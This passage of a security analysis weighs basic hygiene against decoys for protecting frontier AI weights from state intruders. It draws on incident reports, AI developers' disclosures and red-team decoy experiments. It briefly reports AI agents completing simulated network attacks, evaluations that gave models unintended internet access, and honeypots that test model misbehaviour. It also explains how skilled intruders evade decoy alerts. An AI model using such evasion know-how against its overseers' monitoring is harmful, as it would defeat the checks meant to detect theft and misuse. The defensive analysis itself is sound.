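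The intrusion at MITRE comes closest to the case that critics of hygiene have in mind. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government and maintains a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, so it knew how intruders work. By its own account, the intruder exploited two zero-days in an Ivanti appliance about ten days before Ivanti disclosed them, and got around multi-factor authentication by taking over sessions that users had already authenticated. With a stolen administrator account, the intruder then moved into the software that ran MITRE's virtual machines. MITRE wrote that it had followed the vendor's and the government's advice on securing the appliance but had not detected this movement. It found no sign that the intruder had reached its core corporate network, which was separate.

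Victims of BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders lasting access, may learn little about the intrusion afterwards. Mandiant found that the group behind one BRICKSTORM campaign copied whole virtual machines that held passwords, including the servers that manage everyone's logins. Monitoring software inside a virtual machine doesn't detect copying from outside. The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, and many organizations kept logs for only 90 days, so they had no record of how the intruders got in. Even logs kept for 360 days would have missed the start of an average intrusion.

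The intruders' targets were also similar to model weights. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that intruders using BRICKSTORM went after technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). In October 2025, the network equipment maker F5 separately disclosed that a state-backed intruder had kept long-term access to its systems and downloaded some of its source code. Source code, like weights, is a set of files that many employees need for their daily work.

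The cases support the claim that states can enter despite good hygiene, since neither the SolarWinds customers nor MITRE could have kept the intruders out by patching. They are weaker evidence that states can reach their goal despite good hygiene, because in both cases the intruder also benefited from a weakness inside the network, such as servers with unrestricted internet access or virtual machines that nobody monitored closely.

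However, investigators of a large organization can almost always find some lapse after the fact, so a lapse alone does not make every state intrusion a hygiene failure. A missing control is convincing evidence for the value of hygiene only if it was on the intruder's path and the intruder had no easy alternative, as with the test account at Microsoft.

### The usual ways in

Mandiant's figures for 2025 draw on more than 500,000 hours of work on incidents. Software exploits accounted for 32 percent of the cases in which investigators could identify how the intruder got in. Voice phishing, in which someone calls an employee or help desk under a false identity, came second with 11 percent. Access that another intruder had already gained accounted for 10 percent, and stolen credentials for 9 percent.

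Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors and reports nearly the same share for exploits, 31 percent. Credential abuse was the first step in 13 percent of breaches but occurred at some point in 39 percent. Judging strong authentication by the entry figures alone would therefore understate its importance, because intruders who enter through a flaw often use someone's password later.

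Neither figure for exploits measures how many intrusions patching would have prevented, because both mix zero-days with flaws that already had a fix. Two flaws that Mandiant describes in detail give a rough idea. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before the fix came out, and six more did so afterwards, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups. For a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, the counts were at least two before and three after. Nine of these 15 groups therefore exploited the flaws after the fixes came out. A company that patched within hours would have shut out most of those nine but would still have been open to the other six.

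Six percent of Mandiant's cases involved malicious insiders. Most of these were North Korean IT workers who got jobs using false or stolen identities, and victims typically took about four months to notice. Patching does not stop an intruder whom the company has hired and given a laptop, but least privilege and careful logging still apply.

Charrier and colleagues counted only 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, 43 of them in products for businesses. They attributed at least ten to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024. Just over half of the zero-days they attributed to state espionage groups were in security appliances and edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access gateways that sit between a network and the internet. Many of these devices can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers, and companies often leave them out of their inventories.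 A developer could therefore have excellent hygiene on every computer its staff use and still miss an intrusion through the devices that states prefer to attack.

### What the samples miss

These numbers cover only intrusions that somebody found. If victims find crude operations more often than skilled ones, the public record overstates the share of state operations that are crude. Suppose, for illustration, that a state runs 60 crude operations and 40 skilled ones, and victims discover half of the crude ones but only a fifth of the skilled ones. The record then contains 30 crude operations and eight skilled ones, so 79 percent of the state's operations appear crude when the true share is 60 percent.

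Mandiant's statistics on entry have a related problem because they cover only cases where the entry route is known. The BRICKSTORM investigations show that long intrusions often last longer than the evidence of how they began, so the most patient intruders, who matter most for weights, are probably underrepresented even among discovered cases. Mandiant's median times to detection, 122 days for espionage and 14 days for all cases, are probably also too low because they exclude intruders who are still inside undetected or who left unnoticed.

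Verizon's sample is even weaker evidence about state intruders, because financially motivated criminals were behind 88 percent of the breaches in it, according to CyberScoop. Verizon's finding that most intruders rely on familiar techniques is useful for a company worried about ransomware, but it would be a mistake to apply it to an OC5 operation.

The count of zero-days is also incomplete. Charrier and colleagues include only those that someone detected and disclosed, and they think their 14 cases in edge devices fall short of the real number because those devices are so hard to monitor. They could attribute only 42 of the 90, so the ten or more attributed to Chinese groups are a minimum. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) notes that 18 of the 42 were attributed to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools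 to governments, so a state without its own researchers can buy what it needs.

The public record probably understates what the best state operations can do, but by an unknown amount. Assuming that hidden operations succeed against everything is a guess, and so is assuming that they don't exist.

### AI and the race to patch

Attackers have become much faster at using new flaws. According to Mandiant, the first attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the release of a fix in 2018. In 2024 it came an average of one day before the fix, and in 2025 an estimated seven days before.

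Companies have not kept up with fixing the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack. Verizon found that the median organization took 43 days to fix such a flaw completely, up from 32 the year before, and that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of them. After a week, 60 to 70 percent were still open, regardless of the year, the number of flaws or the organization's maturity. This is evidence against the view that a good security team can achieve prompt patching through effort alone.

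We can use these figures to calculate the number of days on which attackers are using a flaw that a company has not yet fixed. The table shows how that number has changed.

| First attack on the flaw | Fix installed after 43 days | After 7 days | On the day of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the fix (2018 average) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day after the fix | 42 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 days before the fix (2025 average) | 50 | 14 | 7 |

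In 2018, attackers exploited flaws slowly enough that a company that took six weeks to patch was safe from the average one. At the attackers' 2025 speed, the same company was exposed for 50 days. RAND's seven-day deadline for critical fixes at SL3 would remove 36 of those days, so fast patching has become more valuable. But even instant patching would leave seven days of exposure, so the company also needs defenses that don't depend on a fix.

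The comparison is rough because it combines an average with a median and the two organizations studied different sets of flaws. A few zero-days that attackers used for months before anyone noticed would also pull the average down, even if attacks on most flaws started after the fix.

These data end in 2025, before AI systems became much better at attacking networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this improvement in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) by having models attack a simulated corporate network on their own. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the network. With the same computing budget, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's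 Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

AISI's simulated network had no defenders who could respond, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks on a well-monitored company, but better evidence about how much of an intruder's labor a model can do. Finding passwords, mapping machines and moving between them takes skilled people a long time, which is one reason a small criminal group attacks fewer targets than a state. If a model can do much of that work, a group in RAND's class OC3 may be able to run operations that used to require OC4. The defender also has less time, because software can move between machines around the clock.

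Attackers may also be using AI to develop zero-day exploits. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first such exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this. One case doesn't establish a trend, and Google only inferred that the attacker used AI.

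AI can help defenders find flaws too, and Charrier and colleagues expect software makers to use it to fix some before anyone exploits them. But each flaw found this way produces another fix that every customer must install. The median organization already had 16 flaws from CISA's list to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security adds in *Security Stagflation* that AI-generated reports of flaws are arriving faster than people can check them, and that some programs for receiving such reports have shut down.

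According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to organizations falling behind on patching, though newer AI models will probably make it worse. A developer can therefore still improve its security with ordinary measures, such as automating updates, removing software it doesn't need and keeping management pages off the internet. Removing software also helps against undiscovered flaws.

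### From entry to theft

The argument against hygiene usually runs from "a state can get in" to "the basics won't save the weights". It skips everything that happens between entry and removal. The chance of theft in a single campaign is roughly a product:

P(theft) = P(entry) × P(reaching the weights after entry) × P(getting them out after reaching them)

Suppose a state intruder has a 95 percent chance of getting into the network, and hygiene can't lower it. In a flat network full of shared passwords, an intruder who gets in has an 80 percent chance of reaching the weights, and then a 90 percent chance of getting them out, so the campaign has a 68 percent chance of success. If segmentation and least privilege cut the chance of reaching the weights to 40 percent, the campaign's chance of success falls to 34 percent, half what it was, even though intruders get in as often as before.

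A state can try again, though. If it runs three independent campaigns, its chance of succeeding at least once is 97 percent against the flat network and 72 percent against the better one. The gap shrinks with every further attempt. Hygiene therefore mostly delays an intruder who keeps trying, unless defenders learn from failed attempts, for instance by discovering one and closing the route it used.

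Good hygiene may also force the intruder to use a scarce zero-day exploit. A leading state can run 100 or more OC4 operations each year, while Google attributed about ten zero-days to Chinese groups in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the scarcity, since one zero-day in a popular product can open hundreds of networks. But each additional victim makes discovery more likely, and after discovery the product's maker issues a fix and the exploit becomes much less useful. A state therefore has reason to save its best exploits for targets that it can't enter with a guessed password.

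Some evidence suggests that hardening software makes it more difficult to attack. Charrier and colleagues found that phone exploits increasingly combine three or more flaws, and that browsers, once a favorite target, accounted for less than 10 percent of zero-days in 2025. They read this as a sign that better browser protection works, although attackers may have become better at hiding. Software makers did this hardening, so the evidence is stronger for hardening in general than for any customer's patching schedule.

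The scarcity argument is weaker for frontier weights than for most secrets. A state that saves its exploits for the best targets would probably count a leading AI developer among them. If AI makes zero-days easy to find, states will also have less reason to save them. Good hygiene would then still keep out criminals and mid-level groups, but it would do less to deter a top-tier state.

The traces that intruders leave in logs are a better reason to invest in hygiene early. The alerts that exposed the SolarWinds operation and Storm-0558 came from ordinary records of logins and mailbox access. The State Department detected Storm-0558 only because it paid for more detailed logs than many of Microsoft's customers had, and because its staff had written their own alert. No decoy appears in the public accounts of these detections, but this is weak evidence against decoys because victims rarely say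 whether they had any.

The detection times are less encouraging. The State Department detected its intruder quickly by the standards of espionage, but it still lost about 60,000 emails. An intruder who has reached the weights may need only hours to copy them, so detection after a month would be far too late. Logs can protect weights only if defenders use them to catch the intruder earlier, during the search for passwords and routes to the weights, or if something else slows the transfer.

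Multi-factor authentication would have blocked the login to Microsoft's test account, but advocates of hygiene are wrong to conclude that it would have kept Russia out. The US government holds the intruders, Midnight Blizzard, responsible for the earlier SolarWinds operation, which showed that they could enter networks by much harder routes. States use simple methods because they work and reveal little about their better ones, so the guessed password doesn't show the limit of what the group could have done.

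We cannot know what the group would have done after failing to guess a password. It might have needed another year, made a mistake that Microsoft noticed, or settled for a different target. There is at least a hint of what UNC5221, the Chinese group that MITRE linked to its own breach, would have done. Mandiant saw it exploit two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months in 2025, despite the maker's efforts to shut it out. Installing the fix for one flaw would have kept out intruders who had no other way in, but it would have delayed UNC5221 by a few months at most.

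## How good is basic security at frontier AI developers?

The argument for postponing decoys applies to the leading AI developers only if their basic security is unfinished, for example if they are still finding forgotten servers and unused accounts. Outsiders can't inspect these companies' networks, so they rely on what the companies publish, the failures that became public, and the guesses of a few people who know the companies' security teams. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has published a lot about its defenses.

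### What Anthropic claims, and against whom

In May 2025, Anthropic began applying protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls but describes only a few in detail. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic had also begun to limit outbound traffic from the systems that hold weights, a measure it considered experimental.

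In February 2026, Anthropic published a longer list of security measures in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. Several of them deal with stolen logins. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations. Someone who steals a valid login therefore can't use it from a home computer. These measures help less against an intruder who controls an employee's laptop.

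Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against criminals, activists, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines the last group as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so they need not be trained spies.

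Anthropic broadened that exclusion on May 14, 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3. Until then, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to the safety policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The second person's approval still hinders the insiders who are now excluded, but Anthropic doesn't claim to stop them. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 report that doing so would take investments beyond what it has achieved.

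ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which is stricter about insiders. RAND includes insiders among the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, whereas Anthropic excludes from ASL-3 the insiders who can get closest to the weights. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic has made no firm commitment to go further on its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to research stronger ones. Security roughly at RAND's SL4 appears only among the recommendations, for instance for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, adds that Anthropic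 dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked the required protections, but did not weaken any existing protections.

### What the other developers say

OpenAI published its most specific security requirements because of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in 2026. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest risk level for hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. It announced isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

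OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail 11 days later. OpenAI wanted to separate its research systems so that a break-in at one would not by itself let an attacker reach the internet or other internal networks. A significant number of workloads were still paused. By September 1, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had restarted its large training run under the new requirements.

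OpenAI designed many of these controls to contain its own models, but a barrier between two networks also slows a human thief. In its posts on Astra, OpenAI does not explain how the new weight protections work or which class of attacker they are meant to stop, so an outsider can't match them to one of RAND's levels.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set security goals in safety frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or computer attacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. These recommendations are for the whole field and don't show which level Google has reached. Meta promises to protect models it considers high-risk against hacking, but for the most dangerous ones, only where protection is technically feasible and commercially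 practicable. xAI aims to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information, and makes no claim about states.

### Still working on the basics in 2026

The recent improvements that Anthropic and OpenAI report are more informative than their lists of controls, because an improvement shows what was missing before. Anthropic began a company-wide hardening effort in early April 2026 and described it on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table draws on that account, Anthropic's other documents, and OpenAI's posts on Astra.

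| Basic practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Planned automatic updates of employees' devices in 2024 | No details in the posts on Astra |
| Access control | From April 2026, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data | In summer 2026, reduced standing privileges |
| Asset inventory | Planned a complete software inventory in 2024, retired old infrastructure in 2026 | Removed shared services that might be vulnerable |
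| Logging | Central logs by 2025, comprehensive records of critical AI development due by January 2027 | Still improving the collection and monitoring of security logs |
| Segmentation | From April 2026, made its computing clusters block outbound traffic by default | Added barriers between risky workloads, the internet and internal networks |

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to its model weights. Eighteen months later, it was still reducing the number of accounts with standing access to the systems that contain them, meaning accounts that can reach those systems at any time without a new approval. The original work may have been slow, or the company may have kept growing and created new accounts, including accounts for AI agents, almost as quickly as it removed old ones. Anthropic says its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, and in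 that situation hygiene can get worse even if the security team makes no mistakes.

The effort also suggests that a lack of security engineers was only part of what was holding the basics back. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Fixes that a security team could not complete alone became possible when management ordered other people to help.

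In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security "and security-adjacent roles", near the bottom of its own target of 5 to 10 percent. RAND's figure for SL3 is at least 5 percent.

Anthropic is still working on basic security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on October 19, 2026, the company writes that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link" and that it must get many small things right. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of these small improvements by July 2027.

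In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security measures, including isolated networks, by four and a half months because it expected these small improvements to do more for safety in the meantime. Advocates of hygiene can fairly cite this decision, but it concerned an expensive research project, so it is weak evidence about whether to plant a few fake passwords.

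### Which controls failed

The public record of security failures at AI developers is short and uneven. Some cases come from company disclosures, some from outside researchers and one from a criminal trial. The table groups the main cases by the control that failed.

| Failed control | Company and year | What happened | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Microsoft, found in 2023 | AI researchers published a link that opened far more cloud storage than they intended | 38 terabytes, including passwords and internal messages |
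| Access control | DeepSeek, 2025 | A database was open to the internet without a password | Chat records and secret keys |
| Access control | xAI, 2025 | An employee left an access key in public code | Use of private and unreleased models |
| Insider monitoring | Google, 2022–23 | An engineer copied files to a personal account | More than 500 files on AI chips and data centers |
| Supplier security | OpenAI, 2025 | An intruder broke into Mixpanel, which analyzed website traffic for OpenAI | Names and email addresses of business customers |
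| Supplier security | Anthropic, 2026 | Workers at data-labeling companies obtained an access key | Use of models, including Claude Mythos Preview |
| Software supply chain | OpenAI, 2026 | An automated process downloaded a tampered programming library | No known theft |
| Release checks | Anthropic, 2026 | The company published internal code in a public software package | Source code of Claude Code, its programming tool |
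| Not public | OpenAI, 2023 | An intruder got into an internal discussion forum | Employees' conversations about AI designs |

Nobody is known to have taken a frontier model's weights in any of these cases. In the two leaks that RAND counted, at Meta and Mistral, the companies had handed over the files themselves, so faster patching would not have prevented either one. Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and copies soon circulated freely online. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

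Most of the failures in the table involve ordinary mistakes with keys, permissions and suppliers, and none is known to have required a zero-day. But skilled intrusions are probably underrepresented here too.

The xAI case shows that an alert does not guarantee a fix. The security company GitGuardian warned the employee about the exposed key on March 2, 2025, but the key still worked on April 30.

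Anthropic's weak point was detection. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarizes the company's August 2026 risk report, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key and used models outside their assigned work. This access remained possible for several weeks, until an outsider alerted the company. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Because Anthropic responded quickly but learned of the problem late, it has more to gain from better detection than xAI had in 2025, though a decoy would have helped only if the contractors had touched it.

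The same risk report describes a logging failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons for about 50,000 people who rated or tested Anthropic's models, many of them employed by outside companies. It also switched off the logs that would have shown this. The filters protect against misuse rather than weight theft, but the failure also revealed an inventory problem, because Anthropic's previous risk report had overlooked these rating platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere.

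Network isolation has also failed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had given its models unintended internet access. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the first incident went undetected for about three months.

An insider can go unnoticed for a long time even when a company keeps good logs. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, spent about a year pasting confidential material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to his own account. Google found the earlier uploads in its records only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. A jury convicted him in January 2026. xAI sued a former engineer in 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential files before leaving for OpenAI.

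Ding's files and OpenAI's forum contained know-how, which is harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a valuable idea can fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, and that a thief may only need to see someone's screen. Weights, by contrast, are enormous files that few people need to copy. A company that loses documents may still guard its weights well, so these two cases are better evidence about general hygiene than about the systems that hold the weights.

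Comparing companies by their number of incidents would also be unfair. Anthropic appears often partly because it publishes long reports about its own failures. A developer that discloses nothing would have a cleaner record and might have worse security.

### Outside estimates

Two people with inside knowledge have publicly estimated where the industry stands on RAND's scale. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, gave his estimate in the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He placed most AI companies between SL2 and SL3, which left them open to even moderately resourced attacks by states, and called this placement an informed guess.

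Thiergart (2025) gave a similar estimate in *Security*, a talk from May of that year. She thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few might have started on parts of SL4, while some were still at a much lower level. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and deals with these companies regularly, but she presented this as her own estimate. She also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. If so, some developers still had stray copies of their weights a year after RAND warned about such copies.

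The two estimates are almost the same, though they were made 15 months apart. The companies may have made little progress, or the guesses may be too rough to show any. Both speakers argue publicly for much stronger security, so they may tend to see current security as worse than it is. But their estimates fit what Anthropic says about its own security. Hardware keys, second-person approval and 5 percent of staff in security roughly match SL3. The excluded insiders and the unfinished work on standing access suggest that the company had not fully reached that level by early 2026.

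Neither estimate covers the security hardening in 2026, which probably raised the level at Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the same controls may stop fewer attackers as AI makes attackers more capable.

### What outsiders can't see

Anthropic has certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which require auditors to examine a company's security controls and how it manages them. The certificates are useful evidence that basic processes exist, but they aren't designed to show whether a foreign intelligence service could reach the weights. Professional testers attack Anthropic's systems to find that out, but the company doesn't publish their detailed results. It also doesn't publish how quickly it installs patches or how many copies of its weights exist. Those two figures would be better evidence of its hygiene than any list of controls.

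Outsiders also can't tell whether someone has already stolen weights. Ladish argued that most state attacks are never detected, citing leaked records of the US National Security Agency that list many targets that never appeared in public reports. A company that does detect a theft may keep quiet. OpenAI told its employees about the forum intrusion in April 2023, but the public learned of it only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury.

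The lack of any known theft by intruders is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose intruders have stolen weights three times, companies detect 40 percent of such thefts, and half of the detected thefts become public. Each theft then has a 20 percent chance of becoming known, and the chance that we would have heard of none of the three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. If companies detected 90 percent and 90 percent of those became public, the chance would be under 1 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show that the lack of reports is reassuring only if you already trust companies to detect thefts and disclose them.

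### Which developers use decoys?

Anthropic is the clearest public example. In October 2024, its plans for ASL-3 included honeypots, such as "fake model weights", that would reveal unauthorized access with few false alarms. It wanted them to be realistic enough to fool intruders so that it could learn about their methods. The May 2025 report mentions honeypots in one sentence, as one of the company's monitoring measures. It doesn't say whether the fake weights were in place, how many decoys there were, or whether anyone had accessed one. The ten notable controls that Anthropic listed in February 2026 don't include decoys, though this doesn't mean it had removed them.

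OpenAI's posts on Astra don't list decoys among the company's protections. *Path to Astra* mentions "honeypots", but these test whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance and aren't meant to catch thieves. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are too general to show whether those companies use decoys, and a company might prefer not to disclose its decoys anyway.

Anthropic and OpenAI both seem able to respond to alerts, as decoys require. When OpenAI's monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI could presumably handle an alert from a decoy in the same way. In 30 minutes, a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy about 225 gigabytes, which is only part of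 a frontier model's weights.

Anthropic used decoys before its basic security was mature. It reported having honeypots in May 2025, almost a year before it began the hardening effort that cut standing access and blocked outbound traffic by default. It has not published any evidence that the honeypots caught anyone.

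## How well do decoys catch skilled intruders?

The best evidence on how well decoys work comes from experiments in which researchers hired professional hackers to attack networks full of decoys, and from a few organizations' reports on their own decoys.

### From placement to response

Suppose a security engineer wants to know whether anyone is going through the passwords on a research server. She creates a fake key for a cloud storage account and saves it in a configuration file among the real ones. The guide *Plant honeytokens* describes Canarytokens, a free service from Thinkst that generates fakes and contacts their owner when someone uses one. The engineer keeps a record of where she put the key somewhere an intruder on the research network can't read it.

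Months later, an intruder copies the file and tries the keys. The fake key opens nothing, but the cloud provider records the attempt, and the engineer's team gets an alert. The team looks up the key on its list and learns which server the intruder copied it from. It can then cancel the real keys in the same file, disconnect the server and search the logs for how the intruder got in.

What triggers the alert depends on the kind of token, and so does what an intruder can get away with.

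| Token | What triggers the alert | What an intruder can do without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cloud key | Someone tries to use it | Copy the key and never try it |
| Fake web address | Someone visits it | Read the address |
| Fake server name | A computer looks it up | Read the name |
| Document with a hidden link | Someone opens it on a connected computer | Open it offline |
| Monitored file | Someone reads or copies it | Copy the whole disk from outside the operating system |

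The last row matters for intruders like the BRICKSTORM group, who copied entire virtual machines. A monitored file inside a copied machine would not have raised an alert, but a fake key would have if the intruders had later tried it.

In September 2026, CISA published its first detailed guidance on planting decoys inside a network. The agency does not reserve them for large companies (Zorz, 2026, *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*). It rates honeytokens low in complexity and honeypots medium to high (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*). MeriTalk's *CISA Issues Guidance for Deploying Cyber Decoys* also mentions "breadcrumbs", clues that lead an intruder toward a decoy.

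CISA is mainly concerned with intruders who log in with stolen passwords and use the network's own administration tools. These intruders are hard to distinguish from employees through ordinary monitoring. Decoys avoid this problem because employees have no reason to touch them.

Suppose a company suffers one intrusion a year and its log monitoring raises 100 false alarms a day. Even if the monitoring flags the intruder, only about one alarm in 36,500 is real. If the company's decoys raise ten false alarms a year and have a 50 percent chance of catching the intruder, about one decoy alarm in 21 is real, and a small team can check all of them properly.

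The remaining false alarms come from curious employees and from software that reads everything, such as virus scanners and backup programs. Fake keys cause fewer of these alarms, because a backup program that copies a key doesn't try to log in with it.

### Three red-teamers and four visits

The most thorough experiments come from a group around Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who leads research on defensive deception at the US National Security Agency. Ferguson-Walter (2022) reviews them in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*. The experiments use red-teamers, professionals who attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

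In the first experiment, an established team of three attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, the team didn't know about the decoys. It targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable, which ran Windows XP, and when attacks failed, it blamed its tools or its typing. Decoys made up 19 percent of the machines on that part of the network but received 83 percent of the attacks.

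Before the second visit, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The team became more cautious and switched to Windows 7 machines, but some of those were decoys too, and the team got no better at telling decoys from real machines. For the third visit, the researchers removed the decoys but claimed they were still there. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labeled real machines as fake, and never realized there were none.

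Before the last visit, the team received the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. It still found the decoys harder to identify than expected, but it now knew what set off an alert. It avoided detection by returning to slower, older techniques and sending no packets on the network.

The fourth visit is probably the closest to an attack by a state, which can buy the same decoy product and study it for as long as it likes. The decoys still slowed the team, but a delay helps only if something else detects the intruder in the meantime. The experiment also had no comparison group, and the three red-teamers learned from each visit, so it can't establish the size of any of these effects.

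### The Tularosa study

Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed a much larger experiment, *The Tularosa Study*, in which more than 130 red-teamers attacked simulated networks over two days. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the first day's data from 123 participants in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical network of 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. For about half of them, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly like real machines but resisted every attack. The instructions asked participants to act as an APT that already had a foothold and wanted to learn about valuable targets without endangering later operations. The instructions also told some participants that the network might contain deception, but it did for only half of them.

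| Result | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected uses of EternalBlue on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants seen taking valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Minutes to first decoy alert, average | – | – | 21 | 12 |
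| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

The researchers deliberately left several machines open to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing. Participants who faced decoys used the attack less and reported far fewer successes overall. Ten percent of them took valuable files, compared with 21 percent of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

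Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. On average, the first alert came within about 20 minutes, while participants took more than two hours to aim Metasploit, the study's most popular attack tool, at a real machine. A defender would have had well over an hour to respond, though this is a rough estimate because the second average includes participants who had no decoys.

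The warning helped the attackers surprisingly little. Participants who had read it contacted a decoy sooner, apparently because they went looking for the deception, and aimed Metasploit at twice as many decoys, but they were less likely to try logging in to one. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for decoys.

The data support the claim that decoys still work when attackers get a vague warning about them. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that decoys may work even better when attackers know about them, but the two groups with decoys reported 2.3 and 1.9 successes, a small difference next to the 8.4 in the group with neither decoys nor a warning. The researchers also made many comparisons and left out the nonsignificant ones for lack of space, so some of the significant results could be due to chance. A warning without decoys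 had no statistically significant effect, although one participant complained of spending most of the day in "rabbit holes" that didn't exist.

Some of the benefit came from doubling the number of machines. Decoys made up half of the network and appeared in 52 percent of the commands that contained an address, about as often as if participants had chosen machines at random. In the earlier experiment, decoys attracted more than four times their share of the attacks, probably because they looked like easy targets. The appearance of decoys may therefore matter as much as their number.

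The perfect detection rate also depends on the unusually high density of decoys. A single packet sent to a decoy triggered an alert. On a network that is half decoys, an intruder who contacts three machines at random has an 88 percent chance of hitting one. If the same 50 decoys were among 5,000 machines, the chance would be 3 percent. An intruder who scans the whole network hits a decoy in either case.

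Participants had little reason to be that careful. They had one day, while more than half said their usual jobs last a week or longer, and they faced no defenders and no penalty for easily detected activity. A state operation with a year to work can contact fewer machines and wait longer between attempts.

The Moonraker study found similar effects with a different technique. Software on the target machines intercepted certain commands from participants and returned false results. Fewer participants completed their task than in the group without deception, and those who did took longer. None of them knew about the deception, so the study provides little evidence about how it would affect an intruder who expects it.

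### The British trials

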